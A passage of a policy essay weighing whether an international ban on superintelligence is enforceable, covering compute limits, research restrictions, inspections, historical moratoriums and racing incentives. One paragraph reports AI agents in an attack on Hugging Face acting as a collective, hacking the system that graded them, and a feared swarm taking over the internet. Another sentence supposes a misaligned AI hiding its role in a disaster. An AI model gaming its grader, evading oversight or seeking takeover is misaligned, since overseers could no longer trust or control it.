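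Both drafts account for improvements in training methods. Miotti expects dangerous AI to need less computing over time, so his draft would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Only MIRI's draft bans research on better methods, because MIRI thinks lowering the limit would eventually stop working.

### How quickly a compute limit wears out

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing required by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 after log(100)/log(*g*) years. The table gives this time for several rates, and the time until 10^22 FLOP is enough, at which point nobody would need permission.

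| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 | 51 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Scher and colleagues use the figure of 3, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. That figure is an average, and progress has been uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could arrive with little warning.

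The rate under a ban could be higher or lower than 3. AI systems that do research could raise it, and the rows for 6 and 16 show how short a delay a compute limit might then provide. But the historical rate comes from a well-funded industry that could test its ideas on ever larger machines. A ban on large training runs would end those tests, which might slow research even if it stayed legal. Nobody has seen what happens to algorithmic progress when computing stops growing, so any single figure for a treaty lasting decades is mostly a guess.

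The amount of computing that superintelligence would take with today's methods is also unknown. If it is 10^30 FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold for about 12.6 years. If it is 10^25 FLOP, the limit would hold for only about two years.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but if they had to divide it by 3 each year, it would fall from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP within ten years. One H100 can do that much computation in under five hours. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer might need between half a day and two days. Enforcing such a limit would require governments to monitor what people do on their own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

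They therefore want to restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training. If a ban held improvement in training methods to 20 percent a year, the limit of 10^24 in the example would last 25 years instead of four. For it to last 50 years, methods would have to improve by less than 10 percent a year.

The longer a ban has to last, the more it depends on restricting research. Someone who wants five years to find out how hard alignment is might get by with controls on chips and a limit that falls every year. A strong pessimist who wants fifty years also has to stop people from having and sharing certain ideas, which is much harder to check than a limit on chips, and so harder to enforce. This weakens the claim that a ban is no harder than alignment.

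### Which safety work could continue

A ban on research also brings back the skeptic's question of how to tell AGI code from other code. Officials can enforce a compute limit just by counting operations, but to restrict research they have to decide whether a new method would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities. Some of the hardest cases will come from safety research.

Scher and colleagues want alignment research to continue during the halt, and hope the world will put much more effort into it. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets countries make voluntary contributions to this research. But MIRI's agreement has no general exemption for it. Whether work is allowed depends on how it affects AI capabilities and inspection, whatever its purpose. Nobody has had to apply the text yet, but it would probably affect the main kinds of safety work as follows.

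| Safety work | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Testing existing models for dangerous behavior | Allowed, and large runs could get an exemption |
| Studying how existing models work inside | Allowed, unless it shows how to make general models much more capable |
| Mathematical theory of alignment | Allowed, unless it leads to much cheaper or more powerful training |
| New ways to train general models to follow instructions | Restricted if they also make the models much more capable |
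| Alignment experiments on new models above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited without an exemption |

The fourth row could cover some of the most useful work, such as the training with human feedback that OpenAI used on GPT-3.5. If someone invented that technique under the agreement, officials could reasonably see it as either a safety method or a large advance in capability. Even if it were legal, nobody could use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had added it to a list of approved techniques.

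A research division with a representative from each member country would make these decisions. Researchers who wanted to obey the law could ask it for a ruling before they began. Alignment work that might also improve capabilities could continue under supervision in the controlled category. But researchers could not freely test their methods on systems more powerful than today's, which is one reason critics think alignment would progress slowly during a pause.

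### Banning one kind of research without the other

Comparing a ban on building advanced AI with a ban on safety research alone is a useful test of how well a law can separate the two kinds of work, though nobody in this debate proposes the second ban.

Research on making AI safer is difficult to separate from research on making it more capable because they share people, models and methods. An engineer who trains a model to obey instructions may be making it safer, more useful or both. A law against safety work alone would have to let companies fix a model that ignores its users, since this is part of making a product, but stop them from fixing the same fault for safety's sake. Inspectors would have to work out why the engineers were fixing it, which would be harder than enforcing a limit on training compute. A ban on building advanced AI is therefore probably no harder to enforce than a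 ban on safety work.

A ban on capabilities research that exempts safety has the same problem in reverse, because companies could declare that their capabilities work was safety research. One of the commenters in 2022 expected companies to get around a ban on AGI just as easily, by declaring that they were only developing AI tools. Suppose inspectors review 1,000 projects that claim to be about safety, and ten are actually trying to make AI more powerful. If the inspectors recognize 90 percent of the disguised projects and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the honest ones, they will catch nine cheats and accuse about 50 innocent teams. If all research on general-purpose AI were illegal, inspectors would only have to show that a project was doing such research.

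Policing both kinds of research may therefore be easier than policing one. But a total ban would stop most of the work that could one day make the ban unnecessary. Amadori's claim that all alignment work makes AI more capable is too broad. If it were true, lawmakers would have no better choice than a total ban. As it is, they could exempt the alignment work that is easiest to recognize, such as testing existing models without retraining them. They could confine the rest to a few supervised laboratories, where inspectors would know everyone involved.

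### Secret projects inside the coalition

The 2022 commenter seems too pessimistic about secret government supercomputers, at least the largest ones. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. A government might disguise a data center as an aluminum smelter, which needs about as much electricity, but inspectors could visit the smelters.

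Smaller clusters are easier to hide but take longer to train a model. The table shows Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard clusters are to find, alongside the training time each would need if its chips ran at half their maximum speed.

| Number of H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
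| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

If the dangerous level is 10^26 FLOP, a secret project would need thousands of chips or would have to go undetected for years. If better methods bring the level down to 10^24, a thousand hidden chips could reach it in less than two weeks, and inspectors would have to find them before then. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1 percent of the lower number, a thousand chips would remain hidden.

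Under MIRI's agreement, inspections of sensitive facilities such as military sites can involve less physical access for foreigners and more reliance on automatic monitoring. No army would accept the agreement without some rule of this kind, but the rule would make inspection weakest where a government is most likely to hide a banned AI project.

The people who work on a secret project may be easier to reach than its chips are to find. They include engineers, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may fear superintelligence. The agreement protects those who report violations and offers them and their families asylum abroad. One well-placed informant could reveal a cluster that satellites had missed. But nobody can count on an informant coming forward, and a government could pick staff who believed in the project and keep them from traveling.

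### Countries outside the agreement

A country that never signs could try to build superintelligence openly. In a separate post, MIRI concedes that a ban cannot eliminate the danger unless it is worldwide. It argues that a coalition including both the United States and China could still slow a rival project and make it easy to notice.

The coalition would rely mainly on controlling chips. Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Non-members' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, and these countries could not easily build an industry to replace them. China, which has far greater resources than most countries, is still struggling to copy each step of the supply chain. Non-members might rent computing power from members, but inspectors would monitor those chips too. Members could also share computing power with countries that joined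 and refuse to import AI services from countries that did not.

This partly answers the worry that firms would move abroad. A company could relocate, but it would have trouble getting chips, and researchers from member countries would be forbidden to help it and could face arrest if they did. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that other countries would have to offer more to recruit them. It would need to do this well, because few people can advance frontier AI and even a handful of them could greatly strengthen a foreign project.

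Countries outside the coalition could also do research that needs few chips. MIRI expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to make up for the coalition's advantage through better methods alone. At the historical rate of improvement, making up for a hundredfold advantage would take about four years. A small, isolated group would probably be much slower, but it might get help from a coalition member that secretly moved its own research there. The coalition could respond with sanctions, sabotage and finally force, as other countries have against Iran's nuclear program. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A single failure like that might defeat a ban on superintelligence, whereas a nuclear treaty can still work after one more country gets the weapons.

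### What nobody could verify

Even with full cooperation, some violations would leave almost nothing to inspect. A few people could use ordinary computers to look for a new approach to AI, and a researcher could work out a better training method on paper and tell nobody. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a large project with many researchers and chips but could miss small ones.

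Such a discovery would be most dangerous if a government held onto it until it had the computers to use it. The agreement leaves data centers in place, so a country that openly breaks it could start training at once, perhaps before anyone can respond. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, and inspectors would have much less to watch. Scher and colleagues decided this was not clearly worth losing today's AI, because they think inspectors can track the chips. Someone who trusts inspectors less, or expects better training methods sooner, might reasonably choose to destroy the chips and factories.

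## What past restraint on dangerous research shows

Nobody has tried to enforce a treaty like MIRI's, but governments have often tried to stop other kinds of dangerous research, and their record gives some idea of how an AI ban might go. In April 2022, commenters under a post by Yudkowsky argued about whether policy could stop AGI. One commenter, usually identified as Yudkowsky himself, told the optimists to win a ban on gain-of-function research before moving on to the much harder problem of AGI. They would gain useful experience if they succeeded and lose their "dangerous optimism" sooner if they failed.

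In October 2022, Nate Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) that if the world cannot agree to ban dangerous biological research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, it will not agree to ban AI research, which is much harder. He treated the pandemic as a warning shot, meaning a disaster small enough to survive but large enough to change people's minds. His argument works only if the biological ban is easier, if people seriously tried to get it, and if governments that fail at one task will also fail at harder ones.

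### What happened to gain-of-function research

The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes gain-of-function research as genetically manipulating organisms to give them new traits or strengthen existing ones. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that make dangerous viruses deadlier or more contagious. In 2011, two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

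Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year in 2012. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop too. Agencies could exempt projects that were urgent for public health or national security. The pause at first halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten. According to a commenter under Yudkowsky's post, the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric feared that the pause would end his work, but the NIH decided that his work did not officially count as gain-of-function research and kept paying for it.

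The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals instead. Even at its strictest, the policy only withheld government funding from some of the research and did not forbid anyone to do it.

The COVID-19 pandemic did not bring the pause back. In 2024, the Biden administration issued stricter rules for overseeing research on dangerous pathogens, to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, after institutions had already prepared for the rules, President Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In his order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he blamed the previous administration for too little oversight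 and warned that unrestricted research of this kind could cause widespread deaths.

The White House fact sheet released with the executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), says that the order ends federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in other countries where oversight is too weak. *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, says that agencies must suspend federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy is ready. They must also develop a strategy to limit and track research that receives no federal money.

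The order is the closest opponents of the research have come to winning, but it is not a ban in the sense used here. It mostly governs what the United States will pay for, and a later president could revoke it. Wain-Hobson, a campaigner against risky virology, says in *Caring, the problem within* that it took 13 years to get this far, that the order came from a very unexpected source, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

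The order may also stop the wrong research. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes parts of the order in its statement *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but says it threatens research that protects Americans from disease. Part of the trouble is the term "gain of function", which came out of policy debates and is not strictly scientific. Officials enforcing MIRI's treaty would have a similar problem deciding which research makes AI "significantly" more capable.

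A reader of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* asked Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would noticeably change his estimate. The order came more than two and a half years later. It should still change the estimate slightly, because it shows that a government can act against an established field of science after most people have stopped expecting it to, but it is hardly evidence that rival governments can act together.

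### How good the comparison is

Dangerous research is in some ways easier to restrict in biology than in AI. Virologists don't do these experiments for profit, so few companies would lose anything if they stopped. Governments pay for much of the work and can end that part by refusing to pay. AI developers sell what they build, and governments expect military advantages from it, so a ban on AI research would have far richer and more powerful opponents.

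A skeptic commenting on Yudkowsky's post argued that a small group with a lot at stake usually defeats a public that cares only a little, and expected many people to fight a ban on algorithms very hard if one ever looked likely. Another commenter answered that smoking bans came roughly fifty years after scientists linked cigarettes to cancer, even though the tobacco industry had much more at stake than any individual smoker. This is a good reason to think persuasion can eventually beat lobbying, though pessimists about alignment seldom think they have fifty years.

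In other ways, AI research is easier to restrict than virus research. The NIH is an old agency that both funds virus research and helps oversee it, and one commenter complained that it does not like listening to outsiders. The same commenter said that everyone in government was asking what to do about AI, but the experts shrugged or disagreed with each other. A virus experiment needs only a small team and a secure laboratory, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive chips, which are easier to detect. Rulers who believed the warnings about superintelligence would also fear for their own lives, a stronger motive than the risk of a laboratory accident.

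Soares is probably right that AI would be harder to ban than gain-of-function research, because countries and companies would have to give up so much more. But his argument also assumes that people tried to ban gain-of-function research and failed. One reply to him pointed out that effective altruists had put far more effort into AI policy than biological risk policy, and that even those working on biological risks mostly did not focus on gain-of-function research. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a LessWrong discussion, reports a vague memory that leading biosecurity people saw easier ways to make progress. The lack of a ban is therefore weaker evidence than if a large campaign for one had failed. Defenders of alignment research similarly argue that too few people have worked on it for its failures to prove much.

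The pandemic may not have been a fair test of how governments respond to a warning. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that American laboratories escaped new restrictions because COVID-19 did not come from them. The post predicts that governments would nearly shut down AI research if the public could blame a large technology company's AI laboratory for millions of deaths. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from, but the argument requires only that nobody could prove an American laboratory was to blame. A disaster with a known culprit might produce a much stronger reaction, but a misaligned AI that was trying to avoid restrictions would have good reason to hide its part in one.

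Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that governments are large and inconsistent, and can be competent at one thing while bungling something easier. He thought this left perhaps a 10 percent chance that they would behave sanely about AGI. As an example, another commenter said that governments have kept the spread of nuclear weapons very slow, which was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because countries had much stronger reasons to want the bomb.

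The LessWrong discussion gives some good reasons to practice on biology first. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least what doesn't. Failure would also do less harm there, whereas a clumsy attempt to regulate AI might antagonize the industry or turn one political party against the idea. But if Wain-Hobson's 13 years are typical, practice would take too long for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years.

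### Technologies that governments gave up

Critics of the skeptics can point to many cases besides gain-of-function research. The legal forum essay on technological restraint, cited earlier for arguing that pessimists should favor restraint, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Its strongest examples come from nuclear weapons. By its count, governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Ten countries are known or believed to have built a bomb, so roughly 70 percent of the programs stopped short of one.

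Countries that gave up nuclear weapons programs did so for different reasons. Sweden gave up its program in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected them and could threaten to withdraw that protection. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as its government prepared to end apartheid. Some of these governments had wanted nuclear weapons badly, so countries do sometimes give up things that are useful to them.

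But this restraint began after the most powerful countries had the bomb. Though the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, neither wanted more nuclear powers, and both could coerce smaller allies. The United States and China could similarly pressure other countries to accept an AI ban, but they would first have to give up the technology themselves. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect them to do so, because none of the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers has disarmed.

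Governments can evidently give up a weapon without a treaty when it is not worth the trouble, as they did with radiological weapons. These would spread radioactive material, sometimes called "death dust", without a nuclear explosion. The United States tested them in Utah around 1950, and Britain and the Soviet Union also explored them. All three abandoned the idea, although diplomats never managed to agree on a treaty against it. The weapons were awkward to store and handle, the material became less radioactive over time, and armies that had nuclear bombs didn't need them. For governments to give up superintelligence for similar reasons, they would have to decide that it was worthless because nobody could control it.

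In the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply routes. Public embarrassment probably did more to end the flights than treaties, which the essay credits with ending such programs. The flights began in 1967 and stopped in 1972, after journalists had exposed them, while the treaty against hostile uses of weather modification dates from 1977. The treaty may have stopped governments from trying again. It also allows research and peaceful uses, and countries still seed clouds to bring rain. A ban on superintelligence couldn't separate research from use in this way, because building the system is itself dangerous.

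The essay argues that such cases are more common than people think. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but few people know that its co-inventor Edward Teller also planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which nobody built. Governments may have considered and dropped other projects without leaving a public record. When people do remember an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

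This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that every powerful technology gets built. But we can't infer from it how often restraint succeeds, because that would also require a count of the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Nobody has made such a count, and many of those attempts are probably forgotten too. The list also mixes deliberate restraint with bad luck, bureaucratic quarrels and projects that cost too much. It includes French hovertrains, for example, but we can learn little from their failure about how to stop something that governments want.

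The essay itself is cautious about AI. It names three features that seem to have helped countries give up technologies on their own:

- The project took a long time, might not pay off, and had no profitable use before it was finished.
- A single institution controlled the technology.
- The public disliked it.

AI lacks these features or has them only weakly. Half a nuclear bomb is useless, but a company can sell every model it makes on the way to superintelligence, and several companies are doing so at once. According to the essay, AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. Public dislike is the feature most likely to change, and campaigners can influence it.

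### What treaties achieved

Countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and signed it, then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on tainted meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program's existence in 1992.

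The Soviet Union's secret bioweapons program is the most worrying precedent for an AI ban. The Soviets violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning, and although the program was enormous, it took about 15 years for an informant to come forward. An AI treaty would have inspectors, which the convention lacked, and large data centers are harder to hide than fermenters, which can pass for vaccine equipment. But a hidden AI project might finish within months, before anyone exposed it.

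The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 worked better. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept to it. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Other countries could detect such tests from far away, so cheating would have been pointless. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop anyone from developing better weapons, because it allowed underground tests. The United States has carried out more nuclear tests since 1963 than before. A limit on training compute alone could have a similar weakness if developers turned to improving algorithms instead.

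Human cloning is a more hopeful case. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon prohibited the cloning of people. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, so the restraint has come mostly from national laws and the disapproval of other scientists. Similar pressures restrain people from editing the genes of embryos that will become children. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, did this in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The prohibition remained in place after he violated it, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive its first serious violation.

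One person who replied to Soares recalls the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". The examples were human cloning, chemical weapons (which are not very effective in modern war) and the gases that damaged the ozone layer (for which industry had good substitutes). Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, as we have seen. By Sandberg's rule, AI would be hard to ban at present, because so many people want more capable systems. But most of them want cures, profits or military power, and would not want a superintelligence that they expected to kill them. If they came to expect that, a ban on AI would look more like the easy cases.

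Individual treaties can support almost any conclusion, so it helps to look at many at once. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of whether treaties achieve their aims and combined the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, but those on other subjects, including security, human rights and the environment, mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make these other treaties more effective.

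An AI ban would be a security treaty, so the average result is discouraging. However, the average includes many treaties that governments can ignore without harming one another. If a country breaks a promise to treat its prisoners better, its neighbors lose nothing and seldom retaliate. If it breaks a trade agreement, its partners suffer and can raise their own tariffs in return, which may be why such agreements work. Countries that feared superintelligence would care a lot whether others complied. They could also retaliate, although doing so by restarting their own AI projects would be dangerous.

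Arms control may also work better than the average suggests. In a 2016 study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for how inclined each government was to make such commitments. Without that adjustment, comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because a country with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining. This kind of adjustment can't fully separate a treaty's effects from countries' reasons for signing it, but the result is evidence against the view that treaties only record what governments would have done anyway.

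### How much the record should change an estimate

Suppose someone gave a worldwide ban on superintelligence a 5 percent chance before considering gain-of-function research. They think a world able to ban superintelligence would have had a 50 percent chance of failing to ban gain-of-function research by now, and a world unable to do so a 90 percent chance. The failure to ban this research should then lower their estimate to about 2.8 percent. Under the earlier assumptions, a strong pessimist should consider a campaign worthwhile if a ban has at least a 1.8 percent chance, so a strong pessimist with this estimate should still support one.

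Soares would probably choose different numbers. He might say that a world able to ban superintelligence would have failed at the easier task of restricting dangerous virus research only 20 percent of the time, and a world unable to ban it 95 percent of the time. The estimate then falls to about 1.1 percent, and the pessimist should drop the campaign. The challenge is therefore serious, but it is decisive only if a world that could succeed with AI would almost certainly have succeeded with viruses. Kokotajlo's point about inconsistent governments is a good reason to doubt that.

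The abandoned nuclear programs and the ban on cloning make a ban plausible enough that anyone who put its chance at one in a million should raise that estimate a lot. The Soviet biological program and the poor average record of treaties are reasons to doubt an estimate as high as one half. For people whose estimates are already a few percent, history probably matters less than what the American and Chinese governments believe about the danger.

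Past moratoriums also offer some evidence of how long a halt might last. Another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum divides them into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The table gives examples of both.

| What stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | 1974 | Scientists resumed under safety guidelines within about two years |
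| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty later banned all but underground tests |
| US funding of some gain-of-function research | 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 |
| Germany's older nuclear reactors | 2011 | The halt was meant to last three months, but Germany went on to close all its reactors by 2023 |
| Cloning of human beings | Late 1990s onward | Many national bans remain in force |

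The intended length of a halt was a poor predictor of its actual length. Germany had other sources of electricity and a popular movement against nuclear power, so a short halt became permanent. The biologists of 1974 wanted to resume their experiments, so they accepted guidelines as soon as they could agree on them. AI companies would presumably behave more like the biologists, unless the public came to oppose AI as many Germans opposed nuclear power.

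These cases support a halt of a few years much better than one of fifty. Some past halts lasted about five years, so there is precedent for pausing that long to find out how hard alignment is. But even the ban on cloning, which few people want to break, is less than thirty years old. A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a better than even chance of lasting that long, so we can't conclude from the cloning ban's survival that it will last fifty. Anyone who wants a ban on AI research because they think alignment needs fifty years, or is impossible, is asking governments to give up something far more valuable than cloning, for longer than they have yet kept the cloning ban.

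## Whether governments could now be brought to agree

The United States would not sign a ban on AI research this month. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported on December 2 that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not advanced since it went to a Senate committee in September. President Trump rejects even global rules much weaker than a ban.

People often go from saying that a ban would not pass today to saying that nobody could bring one about, which is a much stronger claim. Counting votes settles whether one would pass today. The stronger claim is a forecast of what governments would do after years of campaigning and perhaps some frightening events, so a skeptic who makes it has to name an obstacle and explain why it will stay. There are four main candidates. Leaders may not believe that superintelligence would kill them. They may expect to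 gain by building it first. Companies and armed forces may block any law that threatens them. The United States and China may each expect the other to cheat.

In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and Senator Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. But Trump could veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each house. Unless he or many Republicans change their minds, the bill cannot become law before his term ends in January 2029. Campaigners who expect superintelligence by then would need to persuade Trump or his party, while those who expect it in 2035 have time to persuade other politicians.

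### Why countries race

A simple model shows how a leader's beliefs affect the decision to race. Suppose a leader values a world without superintelligence at 60, building it first at 100, the rival building it first at 20, and extinction at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 60 on average if everyone survives. Let *k* be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, no matter who builds it. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

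| Chance of extinction (*k*) | This country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | Race | 90 | 54 |
| 70% | Hold back | 60 | 6 |
| 70% | Race | 30 | 18 |
| 100% | Hold back | 60 | 0 |
| 100% | Race | 0 | 0 |

At 10 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 54 each, although each would have got 60 if both had stopped. Scher and colleagues describe AI developers who fear a catastrophe as stuck in this sort of collective action problem. They mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

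At 100 percent, holding back is never worse than racing, and is far better if the rival holds back too. At 70 percent, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. The threshold is 40 percent, above which a leader who is sure that the rival has stopped would rather stop too.

How sure the leader has to be that the rival will hold back also depends on *k*. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is greater than 2(1 − *k*)/(3*k*). That is 67 percent if *k* is 50 percent, 29 percent if *k* is 70 percent, and 7 percent if *k* is 90 percent. A leader who is frightened enough can therefore choose to hold back even if the rival probably won't.

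Inspections can supply some of the missing trust, but they don't make either country more afraid of AI. If *k* is 10 percent and inspectors prove that the rival has stopped, racing is still worth 90 and stopping only 60. A treaty would then need penalties that take more than 30 from a country that cheats. The two countries could agree on such penalties, since both gain by stopping together, but each gains only 6, compared with 42 if *k* is 70 percent. The cost and embarrassment of foreign inspections might easily outweigh a gain of 6.

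In the model, leaders consider their own superintelligence as dangerous as the rival's. Suppose instead that a leader puts the risk at 10 percent for their own and 70 percent for the rival's. If the rival races, holding back is worth 6 to the leader and racing is worth 48, so the leader has even more reason to race than when both risks were 10 percent. Campaigners make a ban less likely if they persuade Washington that Chinese AI would kill everyone but not that American AI would.

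Leaders might also hold back because being first looks less valuable. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in *The Cairo Review*, disputes the common belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins the contest between the United States and China. If being first is worth 65 rather than 100, a leader whose rival has stopped would stop too at any risk above about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an argument about military strategy could help a ban as much as an argument about alignment.

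### Pessimism that outsiders can check

A ban on these terms depends mostly on persuading others to share the pessimism, and leaders have good reasons to resist it. A rival who warns them about superintelligence may just want them to slow down, and a company that does so may be advertising how powerful its products are. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* anticipated part of this problem in 2021. It said that the case for doom, if true, should be easy for smart people outside the field to verify. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had written hundreds of thousands of words to show that alignment was hard, but that nobody had persuasively explained why the current research was doomed.

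Anthropic's delay of a training run is an example of a warning that outsiders cannot easily check. The software blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the run's original date or will see the day it starts. The blogger has heard AI companies call their work too dangerous since 2019, but still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because its October prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

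Independent investigations of real incidents are easier to believe. Amodei says the July attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors convinced him that AI progress must slow down. He describes the agents in the attack as a collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

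Someone could study the same attack and become more optimistic. A commenter on the 2021 post expected Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, to treat failures of this kind as evidence that alignment is easy, since engineers notice a problem and fix it. Another commenter asked whether campaigners needed to convince LeCun or only governments and the public. That is a fair point about politics, but officials will ask prominent scientists what an incident means, and if the scientists disagree, officials can choose the answer they prefer.

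Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, then learns of an incident that is four times as likely if it would as if it wouldn't. The estimate should rise to about 17 percent. A second, independent incident of the same strength would raise it to 46 percent, just over the 40 percent at which this leader would stop if the rival did. Leaders therefore don't need proof that superintelligence would kill everyone before they agree to stop, but one attack with no deaths probably wouldn't persuade someone who started out unworried.

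Sanders relies mainly on experts. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that in his December speech he cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Voters can check that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, even though few can check his estimate.

Hinton's estimate is below 40 percent, so the leader in the table would still race. Sanders draws the opposite conclusion because he would "rather be safe than sorry" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). In the model, this means giving extinction a value far below zero. A leader who values extinction at −300 would stop at any risk above 10 percent, provided the rival stopped too. Even if campaigners cannot persuade a president that extinction is likely,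 they might still persuade the president that a 10 percent chance of it is intolerable.

### What people predicted in 2021 and 2022

Skeptics in those years predicted that experts would not agree about the danger, that China could not be part of any deal, and that governments would act only after a visible disaster. We can now test these predictions, at least roughly.

The first has turned out partly wrong. In 2021, a commenter said that Yudkowsky's pessimism had not persuaded even most alignment researchers. Four years later, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to the think tank IFP's summary, they claimed that their employers were close to fully automating AI research, that this would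 pose serious risks, and that governments should build the option to control its pace. They risked money and careers by saying so. But they were agreeing that AI research could soon become dangerously fast, not that alignment is nearly hopeless.

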